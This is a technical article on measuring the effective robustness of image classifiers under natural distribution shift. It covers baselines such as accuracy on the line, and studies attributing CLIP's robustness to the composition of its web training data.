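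Miller, Taori and colleagues point out in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that even guessing can raise ρ. If a random half of a standard model's answers were replaced with guesses among 1,000 classes, its ID accuracy would fall from 90% to about 45%, and its accuracy under the invented shift from 84.5% to about 42%. The baseline for a model with 45% ID accuracy is only 33%, so ρ would rise from zero to about +9 points. Something similar happens with real models. In Taori and colleagues' results, a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with defocus blur gets 31.9% on ImageNet, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its ρ on ImageNetV2 is +1.3 points, slightly higher than that of one of the strongest networks in the study.

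A NeurIPS reviewer of Taori and colleagues' paper noticed a gap in the definition of τ. The obvious baseline for a new way of training a ResNet-50 is an ordinary ResNet-50, but a new architecture has no obvious baseline f, so the value of τ depends on which one the researcher chooses.

Some papers from 2026 use "effective robustness" to mean something else, the plain ratio of shifted to ID accuracy. That ratio is about 0.92 for both C and D. For standard models on the invented baseline, it rises from 0.89 at 80% ID accuracy to 0.94 at 90%, so it still depends on ID accuracy, which ρ is meant to correct for. Readers can usually tell which measure a table contains, because standard models have a ρ near zero and a ratio not far below one.

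### 204 models in 213 test conditions

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which took about a billion predictions. They describe 78 standard models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, 86 models with a robustness intervention, and 30 models trained on much more data than the ImageNet training set. (These counts add up to 194, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

Most of the conditions were synthetic, including the ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities and adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes computed to make a particular model fail. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. The comparison below uses one frame from each video.

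The table gives r² for the baseline, the share of the variation among standard models that the line accounts for. The last two columns show whether models that hold up unusually well under synthetic changes also do so under the natural shift, by giving the correlation between the two kinds of effective robustness across the non-standard models.

| Natural shift | r² of the baseline | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with attacks |
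|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | 0.95 | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The baseline fits well on the first three sets. YTBB-Robust is noisier, probably because its 24 broad categories match ImageNet's classes poorly, and both video sets are small, with 1,109 and 2,530 images.

Most models with a robustness intervention landed close to the line, so they did about as well under natural shift as standard models of the same accuracy. The main exceptions on ImageNetV2 were models trained on more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had a ρ of 1.5. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), trained with a Google collection of 300 million images, had a ρ of 1.1, because its accuracy fell 7.5 points instead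 of the expected 8.6. However, a large training set did not guarantee a gain, since a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had a ρ of −0.23.

These gains are close to the smallest the test can detect. Sampling error alone is about 0.8 points, and BN-Inception, a standard model with no special training, lies one point above the line. The ImageNetV2 results support the conclusion that more data helps slightly across several models, but they don't support ranking the models by ρ.

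Taori and colleagues also tested the effect of data directly by training models on subsets of ImageNet, some with between a half and a thirty-second of the images and others with 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on ImageNetV2 unchanged. More images of the same kind seem to move a model along the line, at least up to ImageNet's size. The larger collections may have helped because their images were more varied, but the experiment didn't test whether size alone helps beyond that point.

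Robustness to synthetic shifts is only weakly linked to robustness on ImageNetV2 and not linked to robustness on ObjectNet. Averaging over many corruptions might hide one that predicts well, so Taori and colleagues also checked each one separately. When they used the published ImageNet-C files, robustness to brightness changes correlated with robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.56) and ObjectNet (0.48). But training on brightness changes did not help, since a ResNet-50 trained that way had an effective robustness (ρ) of −0.28 on ImageNetV2. Some other property of the models probably improves both kinds of robustness.

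### Exceptions on video frames and artwork

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, did help with one kind of natural shift, the changes between neighbouring video frames. The ID score is accuracy on one frame of each video. The shifted score counts a video as correct only if the model also classifies every one of up to 20 neighbouring frames correctly, all of which people judged similar to the first. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes.

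Adversarial training reduced accuracy. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average ρ of 4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust but an average τ of −8.5, so an ordinary ResNet-50 got far more of the hardest frames right, even though it lost more accuracy between the two tests. On YTBB-Robust, their average τ was −0.7. NoisyStudent had both high accuracy and a substantial ρ, with 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust.

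On single frames from YTBB-Robust, some simple augmentations passed both tests. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed pictures gave a ρ of 5.4 points and a τ of 6.3, and training on pictures with added Gaussian noise gave 3.6 and 4.0. Perhaps compressed video resembles compressed photographs, but Taori and colleagues do not establish the cause. The augmentations did not consistently help on the other natural shifts.

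ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, is a larger exception. Models trained on more data reached a ρ of up to 29.1 points there, although the extra data may have contained many renditions. Several methods that used only ImageNet's training images also worked:

| Method | ρ on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a network that filters noise from its internal features | 22.7 points |
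| DeepAugment with AugMix, on a ResNeXt-101 | 11.2 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix, on a ResNet-50 | 10.2 points |
| AdvProp, another form of training on attacked images | 7.5 points |

DeepAugment makes new training images by distorting the internal numbers of a second network and passing existing images through it, and AugMix blends several altered copies of an image. The first method in the table had a τ of 5.7 points, so it raised ImageNet-R accuracy even though it lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Among the methods that used no extra data, AdvProp had the highest ImageNet-R accuracy, at 57.8%, partly because it started from a more accurate network.

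For interventions other than adversarial training, robustness to corruptions correlated with robustness on ImageNet-R (0.76), so synthetic tests can help predict robustness to some natural shifts. But the same DeepAugment models had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, so a researcher who tested only on ImageNet-R would have drawn much too broad a conclusion.

### Claims about interventions that did not hold up

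In tests on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the robustness methods available in 2020 did not help with ordinary changes in photographs, although their developers had hoped that training against noise, blur or attacks would do so. The methods did work on synthetic images. For example, DeepAugment with AugMix gave a ResNet-50 a ρ of 14.2 points on ImageNet-C, slightly more than the 13.3 points from training directly on four of its corruptions.

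Claims that newer architectures were more robust also lost most of their support. Newer networks scored higher on natural shifts, but only by about as much as their higher ImageNet accuracy predicted. A paper therefore has to show a gain beyond that prediction before it can credit the design with special robustness.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected to Taori and colleagues' use of ImageNetV2 as the main example, because Engstrom and colleagues had just traced much of its accuracy drop to how its images were selected. The objection matters less for ρ than for the accuracy drop, because harder images mostly lower the baseline rather than change a model's distance from it. But the reviewer was right that ObjectNet is a clearer case of changed conditions. Its correlations with synthetic robustness are even weaker than ImageNetV2's, so making it the main example would have strengthened the paper's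 conclusion.

### Accuracy on the line

The baseline is useful only if ordinary models really do follow a common trend. Older theory gave little reason to expect one. It bounds the difference between ID and shifted accuracy by a distance between the two distributions:

|acc₁ − acc₂| ≤ d

When d is large, the bound allows two models with equal ID accuracy to have very different shifted accuracies. Miller and colleagues tested how often this happens, using more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. They used the probit scale, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which behaves much like the logit. Some of their results follow.

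| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | test images with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
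| Computer-drawn objects | the same task with altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, after pretraining on ImageNet | new camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, from scratch | new camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The computer-drawn objects come from a task in which the model estimates an object's pose, so the trend isn't limited to classification or to test sets that copy an earlier one.

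On CIFAR-10.2, even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a picture by finding similar training pictures, fell on the same line as deep networks. Miller and colleagues also varied model size, optimiser, length of training and the share of the training set used, from 1% to 80%. Each change moved models along the line, with an R² of 0.99. This close relationship between ID accuracy and shifted accuracy across many models is called accuracy on the line.

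Miller and colleagues turned it into a precise conjecture. For shifts such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, they propose that there is a slope and an offset such that every model trained by ERM satisfies

|Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + offset) − acc₂| ≤ 0.01

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In words, the line predicts shifted accuracy to within one percentage point. If this is true for the shifts that matter to a user, choosing the best model for them is the same as choosing the one with the best ID accuracy. A method that claims robustness then has to put a model above the line, and Miller and colleagues recommend that papers show this in a scatter plot with many other models.

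The wildlife trend for networks trained from scratch doesn't meet that standard. Its R² of 0.536 leaves nearly half the variation unexplained, although Miller and colleagues list the dataset among those with precise trends. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different, tighter line. On the satellite images, pretrained networks followed the same line as the others, so pretraining doesn't always change the trend.

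### How a common line can arise

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model that produces such a line. Let there be two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Inputs of class y scatter around the point yμ in a space of d dimensions, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 answers with the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so

Φ⁻¹(acc₁) = θ·μ/σ

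Now let the shift move the centre to αμ + cΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and change the spread to γσ. The same calculation gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + c(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector. The product θ·Δ is therefore typically about 1/√d, and the last term nearly disappears. Every classifier then falls close to a line with slope α/γ, regardless of how its developer chose θ.

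The argument assumes that the shift Δ is independent of the models. If someone picks Δ knowing which classifiers they will test, θ·Δ need not be small and the linear trend can fail. Choosing images because a model misclassifies them violates the same assumption, which is consistent with the sharp bend in the trend on ImageNet-A. A model may also rise above the line if its developer trains it with extra data that carries information about Δ.

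This model only begins to explain real image classifiers. Photographs don't form two round clouds, deep networks aren't linear, and the model produces a line with no offset, while the conjecture for real test sets includes one. But the model does predict something Miller and colleagues could check: the linear relationship should weaken when the shift changes the pattern of variation in the images as well as its amount.

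### Shifts without a reliable line

Miller and colleagues tested that prediction with Gaussian noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, but ordinary Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, which alters the pattern of variation. On CIFAR-10 pictures with this noise, the line had an R² of only 0.44. When they added noise with the same correlations between pixels as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93. The toy model's prediction held in this case, but the model doesn't explain why the line stays so precise under fog.

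Relying on ID accuracy is riskier for medical images. In Camelyon17, models classify small patches of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals by whether they contain tumour. The shifted images come from a hospital not in the training data, where staining and imaging differ. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, shifted accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%, so choosing by ID accuracy could leave a hospital with a useless classifier.

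Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the scatter in Camelyon17, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably. Miller and colleagues suspect that patches from one slide or hospital are so alike that the test set contains much less independent information than its size suggests. When they imitated this by filling a CIFAR-10 test set with altered copies of a few pictures, the scatter grew. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is the cause in Camelyon17.

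ID and shifted accuracy can even be negatively correlated. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that this can happen when noisy data is combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the class. They also prove a lower bound on shifted error for a linear classifier under these conditions. Picking the model with the best ID accuracy would then tend to pick one of the worst for the shifted images. Accuracy on the line therefore needs checking for each shift, with models like the ones under consideration.

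### How the baseline, the scale and the labels change the result

Since ρ is a distance from a fitted line, it changes when the line does. Taori and colleagues fit their line to standard models only. A researcher who also included models trained on a billion images would get a higher line in places, and so a lower ρ for the models they wanted to test. A fair baseline is hardest to define when the models have learned from different data.

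The choice of scale can matter just as much. In the invented case from earlier, suppose the only standard models had ID accuracies between 60% and 80%, with shifted accuracies from 47.6% to 70.8%. A straight line through the two end points in ordinary percentages predicts a shifted accuracy of 82.4% for a model with 90% ID accuracy. Model D, at 83%, then has a ρ of +0.6 points. The logit line passes through the same two points but predicts 84.5%, which makes D's ρ −1.5 points. The sign of ρ therefore depends on the scale used to extend the trend. This affects the strongest models most, because few standard models have similar accuracy.

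Good evidence supports the logit and probit scales. Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues both found that these scales gave the best fits, or much better fits than plain percentages. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that a logit line was the best way to control for accuracy, and asked what users should do if it didn't fit a future dataset. Taori and colleagues had already needed two separate lines for ImageNet-A. Another reviewer replied that a test set might be interesting precisely because the line didn't fit it. That is a fair reason to plot the models first, but ρ has no clear meaning on such a dataset.

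Label errors affect ρ, but refitting the baseline would remove most of the effect if the errors lowered every model's accuracy in the same pattern. Guo tested whether this happens on ImageNet-Hard, the test set that keeps images CLIP got wrong. Guo fitted a logit line to 67 supervised classifiers and measured how far other models lay from it, once with the original labels and once with the corrected ones. The table gives the average ρ for the study's 22 zero-shot models.

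| Part of ImageNet-Hard | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole set | −3.7 | +2.1 |
| Images from ImageNet, corrected by people | −12.5 | −8.4 |
| Images from other sources, corrected by AI models | +6.5 | +14.7 |

On the whole set, zero-shot models look less robust than supervised models of the same ImageNet accuracy when scored with the original answers, but more robust when scored with the corrected ones. Sampling error can't account for this change, because the 95% intervals run from −4.2 to −3.2 with the original answers and from 1.5 to 2.7 with the corrected ones. On the half with human corrections, the average also rises but stays well below zero.

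The change of sign therefore depends on the other half, where the evidence is weaker. Guo had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge those labels, and added a new answer when both named the same class. An image-text model had helped propose the classes they could choose from, which might favour similar models. Leaving out the three models that made the proposals barely changed the result; the average still went from −3.9 to +1.9. This check doesn't fully remove the concern, because other image-text models may share the proposers' tendencies.

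Guo suggests that the wrong labels may hurt image-text models most because CLIP screened the images, but says this is untested. Screening with CLIP could also lower these models' ρ on correctly labelled images, since models similar to CLIP may fail on many of the same images. The −8.4 on the human-corrected half is therefore weak evidence that zero-shot models handle hard photographs badly in general.

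The correction also changed the order of the models. About three-quarters of pairs kept their order when Guo ranked models by effective robustness, compared with about 95% when Guo ranked them by accuracy on the same benchmark. Subtracting the baseline removes most of the large differences between models, and label errors can more easily reverse the small ones that remain.

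## When the training data already contains the shift

How robust a zero-shot model looks also depends on its training data. CLIP, for example, was trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web, which may have included drawings.

CLIP's strong results made this question urgent. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* compared the best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy. On seven natural shifts, the ResNet made about five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet. The zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy. Even a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, gets 69.2% on ImageNet-R, where an ordinary ResNet-50 gets 36.1%. On ImageNet itself, the same CLIP model gets 63.4%, about 13 points less than the ResNet-50.

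Some of the lead came from the fact that CLIP could be given its own class names for each test set. One of the video test sets has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so testers count an ImageNet model as correct if it predicts "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Writing class descriptions to suit each test set raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly because of gains on a few sets whose classes match ImageNet's poorly.

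The CLIP paper concluded that zero-shot models can be much more robust than ImageNet classifiers, but it did not establish why. Fitting CLIP to ImageNet's labels removed most of the advantage, which suggested that training on ImageNet partly explained the difference. The paper also named CLIP's large, varied training set and its use of language as possible causes.

### Separating language, size and source

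In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the source of the images, the text used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a network for matching each image to its own caption rather than to others.

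To isolate the effect of text, they needed the same images with both captions and class labels. Many of ImageNet's training images come from Flickr, so they looked up the original titles, descriptions and tags and recovered text for 463,622 of them. The text contains the name of the image's class in 94% of cases. They then trained a CLIP model on the captions and a classifier with the same vision network on the labels. On most natural shifts, the two kinds of model showed roughly the same relationship between standard and shifted accuracy, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

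A weakness of this experiment is that both models were far less accurate than useful models are. On ImageNet, the model trained on captions reached only 31.5%, and the classifier reached 48.7%. In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues instead kept a varied set of images and removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They started with a network that had learned from the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and trained it further as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions mention exactly one ImageNet class.

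| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class names found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model was nearly as accurate as CLIP and had similar effective robustness. Its labels still came from text, but only through simple word matching.

Prompts and the loss function did not explain CLIP's robustness either. None of more than a hundred combinations of prompt templates and class names raised effective robustness more than replacing some of the model's answers with guesses would. Contrastive training on ImageNet's images gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images as the explanation, citing subset experiments by Taori and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues.

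They concluded that the source of the training images accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Their claim that language supervision contributes little is less settled, and *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) soon argued that training on captions does make models more robust. The finding about data is better supported, but it doesn't explain why the source matters. A web collection might help because its photographs show objects from more angles and in more places, or because it includes the same kinds of drawings as the test sets.

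### A baseline with two in-distribution tests

The measurement may also favour CLIP. These studies all calculated CLIP's effective robustness with ImageNet as the ID test, although CLIP was not trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of ID test can determine the result.

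They replaced the single ID accuracy with two, one for each source of training data. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on held-out web images, the shifted accuracy to expect is β(x, y), where

logit β(x, y) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

and effective robustness is again the actual shifted accuracy minus β. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose w₁ and w₂ are both 0.5 and b is 0.

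| | Trained on | ImageNet | Web test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | ImageNet | 80% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Model F | web images | 60% | 80% | 71.0% |

Both models lie exactly on the plane, so neither has any effective robustness. With ImageNet as the only ID test, the baseline is other ImageNet-trained models. If these models do worse on web images by the same amount as E, measured in logits, then one with F's 60% on ImageNet would get only 27% on the web test and 42.9% on the shifted test. Model F therefore seems to have an effective robustness of 28 points. With the web test as the only ID test and web-trained models as the baseline, E seems to have 29 points. A model looks robust whenever the ID test comes from data it did not train on, because its ID accuracy is then low for its capability.

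Shi and colleagues found the same reversal with real models. On ImageNetV2, models trained on YFCC mostly looked more robust than models trained on ImageNet when judged by ImageNet accuracy, but mostly less robust when judged by accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

They then compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on 15 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They fitted the baseline to 107 models, including some trained on mixtures of the two sources. The table gives the LAION models' average effective robustness minus that of the ImageNet models.

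| Shifted test set | ImageNet as the only ID test | ImageNet and LAION as ID tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 2.6 points | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 18.9 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 16.3 | −0.4 |
| ObjectNet | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 11.0 | 0.0 |

The advantage almost completely disappears. The plane also fits much better than the line, raising the share of variation that the baseline explains on ImageNet-R from 22% to 98%. ImageNet models tested on sets related to CIFAR-10 lost an apparent advantage over CIFAR-10 models in the same way, so the problem isn't limited to image-text models.

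The averages are near zero partly because the regression was fitted to both groups of models. Accuracy on LAION images largely identifies a model's group, so the regression can absorb much of any consistent difference between the groups. Models left out of the fit give a fairer test. For CLIP models that others had trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points with one ID test to 1.3 with two. On ImageNet-R it was still 7.5 points with two, so the two ID accuracies don't fully explain performance there.

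CLIP still gains from web images, since a LAION model gets many more drawings right than an ImageNet model of equal ImageNet accuracy. Shi and colleagues found that the LAION model's accuracy on ordinary LAION images already predicts its higher accuracy on drawings. Some of those LAION images may be drawings too, in which case the second ID test measures part of the same skill as the shifted test. The LAION test labels also come from matching captions to class names, without human checking.

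The method requires held-out images from each model's training source, so researchers can't apply it directly to OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data is private. Shi and colleagues warn that test sets like ImageNet-Sketch may be more familiar to web-trained models than to ImageNet classifiers.

### Removing the training images closest to the test

The training data may contain copies of the test images. CLIP's developers looked for copies across 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. They estimated that the copies raised accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven of the sets, and by 0.6 at most. They couldn't check how many copies their detector had missed among the 400 million training images. A training image can also be very similar to a test image without being a copy.

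Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied this wider kind of overlap in LAION-400M, a public dataset about the size of CLIP's. They measured how similar two images were by the cosine similarity of their CLIP features, which reflects both content and style. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 35% of the sketches with nothing similar in that dataset, and up to 69% of those with a copy in it.

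That correlation doesn't prove that similar images cause the high scores, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more often copied. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. For each test image, they found the closest match in ImageNet's training set. They then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that match was, so that no test image had a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet.

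The starting dataset was a version of LAION with about 200 million images after near-duplicates were removed, plus ImageNet's training images. The table shows the accuracy of a ViT-B/32 CLIP model trained on each set.

| LAION images removed | Number | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| closest to Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
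| closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

Removing the training images most similar to the test images lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 5 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3 on ImageNet-R. A model trained only on ImageNet that scores 68.3% on ImageNet would get roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The pruned CLIP model got 44.8%, about 30 points more, even though its training images were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's are. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that highly similar training images are one cause of CLIP's performance but not the main one.

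However, the pruning removed only sketches that closely resembled a test sketch, so the model could still learn what drawings look like from drawings of other things. The team acknowledged this and explained that testing CLIP on an unseen style would require a classifier that could recognise every image in that style.

### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built such a classifier for their next study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image was natural if it kept fine texture, as a photograph does, and a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, as in a sketch or most paintings. Collages and pictures consisting mainly of text were ambiguous.

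The researchers used 13,000 of the labelled images to train classifiers that sort pictures by style. They added an image to a new training set only if the classifier's confidence reached a threshold at which 98% of its selections from labelled validation images had been correct. They applied this method to the 200-million-image version of LAION to create LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. They also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, because several contained the wrong kind of picture. For example, at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R were natural images.

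They then trained CLIP from scratch on several training sets of 57 million images each. The accuracies below are averages over five cleaned test sets of natural images and seven of renditions, which include ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training set | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
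| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained with them, but no less accurate on natural images. Replacing 13 million of the training photographs with renditions restored accuracy on renditions. Since the training sets were equally large, their size can't explain the difference.

This is strong evidence that CLIP recognises artwork largely because it trained on artwork. The strict filter also discarded many ordinary photographs, but the good results on natural images suggest that this did little harm. With 98% precision, about a million images in LAION-Natural may not be natural, and any renditions among them would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. The main uncertainty is scale, because the largest of these training sets was about a seventh the size of CLIP's 400 million images. The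 relative loss was steady between 4 million and 57 million images, so there's no sign that it would vanish with more data, but nobody tested it at CLIP's scale.

The two studies' results are compatible because the experiments removed different things, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that the second study directly challenges the first. When the team ran its style classifiers on the pruned training set from 2023, at least 6.4% of the images, or more than 11 million, were still renditions. Pruning had removed the sketches most similar to the test images, but the model could still learn the style from millions of other renditions. The model trained on LAION-Natural had almost no examples of the style. Such examples therefore matter much more than close matches to particular test images, which have only a small effect.

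Renditions don't explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain photographs, models trained on LAION-Natural had the same effective robustness as models trained on LAION's full mixture of images. By the usual single-ID measure, training on web photographs still gives an advantage on shifted photographs. This advantage may come from the web photographs' greater variety or from the mismatched ID test that Shi and colleagues described.

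Training on natural images also helps somewhat with renditions. When the team added renditions to sets of natural images, models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on artwork.

### Combining a known style with a known object

A model that has seen photographs of dogs and sketches of cats might recognise a sketch of a dog. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. It would explain why CLIP did so well after the pruning in 2023, since most of the objects and the style were still in the training data, even where the closest combinations were missing.

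Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) by controlling which styles and classes appeared in training. They started with captioned collections of mostly photographs, such as Fang and colleagues' ImageNet-Captions. To these they added pictures from DomainNet, a dataset with the same classes in several styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches, and quick doodles called quickdraw. They kept the training sets at similar sizes and always tested on the same classes in the style under study. The results for sketches are below.

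| Training images | Accuracy on test sketches |
|---|---|
| photographs only | 19.5% |
| photographs and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| photographs and every style except sketches | 30.1% |
| photographs, every other style, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| photographs, every other style, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| photographs and every style, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

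Training on clip art, paintings and other styles raised accuracy on sketches by almost 11 points, although the model was trained on no DomainNet sketches. The model therefore generalised to a new style. The gain closes about 43% of the gap between training on photographs only, the lowest benchmark, and training on sketches of the tested classes, the highest. Adding sketches of suitable other objects closes about 70%.

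Surprisingly, sketches of the other DomainNet classes didn't help. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. Those classes were also among the possible answers in the test, and the model had only seen sketches of them, so it could learn that a sketch always belongs to one of them. They tested this by replacing those sketches with ImageNet-Sketch pictures of classes that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy rose by almost 9 points, which supports the explanation. But the replacements also came from a different dataset with different classes, which could account for some of the gain.

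Training on a style does not guarantee that a model can recognise new classes in that style. Even with many styles in training, one model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes. The network's internal features for doodles were less similar to its features for other styles, so it may have learned to process doodles separately.

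Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation could explain the pruning study's results, but say that this needs further analysis. Their own training sets ranged from about 0.5 million to 10 million images, much smaller than LAION. They also found that both ordinary classifiers and CLIP gained from more varied styles, but that CLIP remained better. They attribute CLIP's advantage to its richer captions, which is a reason to think that language contributes something.

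### Backgrounds that are common across the web

Wide training data can teach a model about drawings, but it may also reinforce spurious correlations found across the web, such as between polar bears and snow. CounterAnimal, a 2024 dataset, tests CLIP models for this. According to *SwordBench* (2026), one part shows animals against their usual backgrounds and the other against uncommon ones, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models are more accurate on the first part, which the dataset's creators took as a sign that the models rely on backgrounds.

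The gap may have causes other than background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) repeated the test after cropping each picture to the animal and turning the background grey, and the gap between the two parts remained. The original gap therefore can't be due to background alone. Animals photographed in unusual places may also be in unusual poses or partly hidden, and masking the background wouldn't remove these differences. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes a related objection to tests of background reliance in general. In its analysis, background caused only a small share of the errors, and a drop in accuracy could just as well come from confusing two similar classes.

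The Waterbirds test avoids much of this difficulty by placing birds on chosen backgrounds. Each picture shows a bird against a background of land or water, and the model only has to decide which kind of bird it is. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports the following accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP.

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
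| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Putting the birds on the wrong background lowered CLIP's score by 18 points for waterbirds and 9 for landbirds. So CLIP does use backgrounds, even if CounterAnimal exaggerates how much. But *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on known spurious correlations and found it more robust than linear classifiers. CLIP was much weaker when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the image contained misleading text. These weaknesses come from matching images to words, so an ordinary classifier would be less likely to have them.

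### What a high score can claim

On one reading of this evidence, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch no longer measure generalisation for web-trained models. If the training data contains millions of drawings, a high score mostly shows that the model learned a style it was trained on. The experiment with LAION-Natural supports this reading for artwork.

Zero-shot CLIP scored 88% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which was lower than the score of a simple linear model applied directly to the pixels. CLIP's developers searched its training data and found almost no images like MNIST's. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix deep learning's underlying weakness on data unlike its training data, and called it "a naive assumption" that a large enough dataset will make everything in-distribution.

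On the other reading, wide coverage in the training data is a legitimate way to make a model reliable for its users. Someone who wants to sort a museum's drawings has no reason to prefer a model that has never seen one. If web training raises accuracy on drawings, the model is more reliable for that job. Fang and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their results and recommended more work on dataset design. Only the description of the result needs to change. A score on ImageNet-R supports the claim that a model recognises renditions, provided that it has not memorised the test images, but not the claim that it can handle styles it has never seen.

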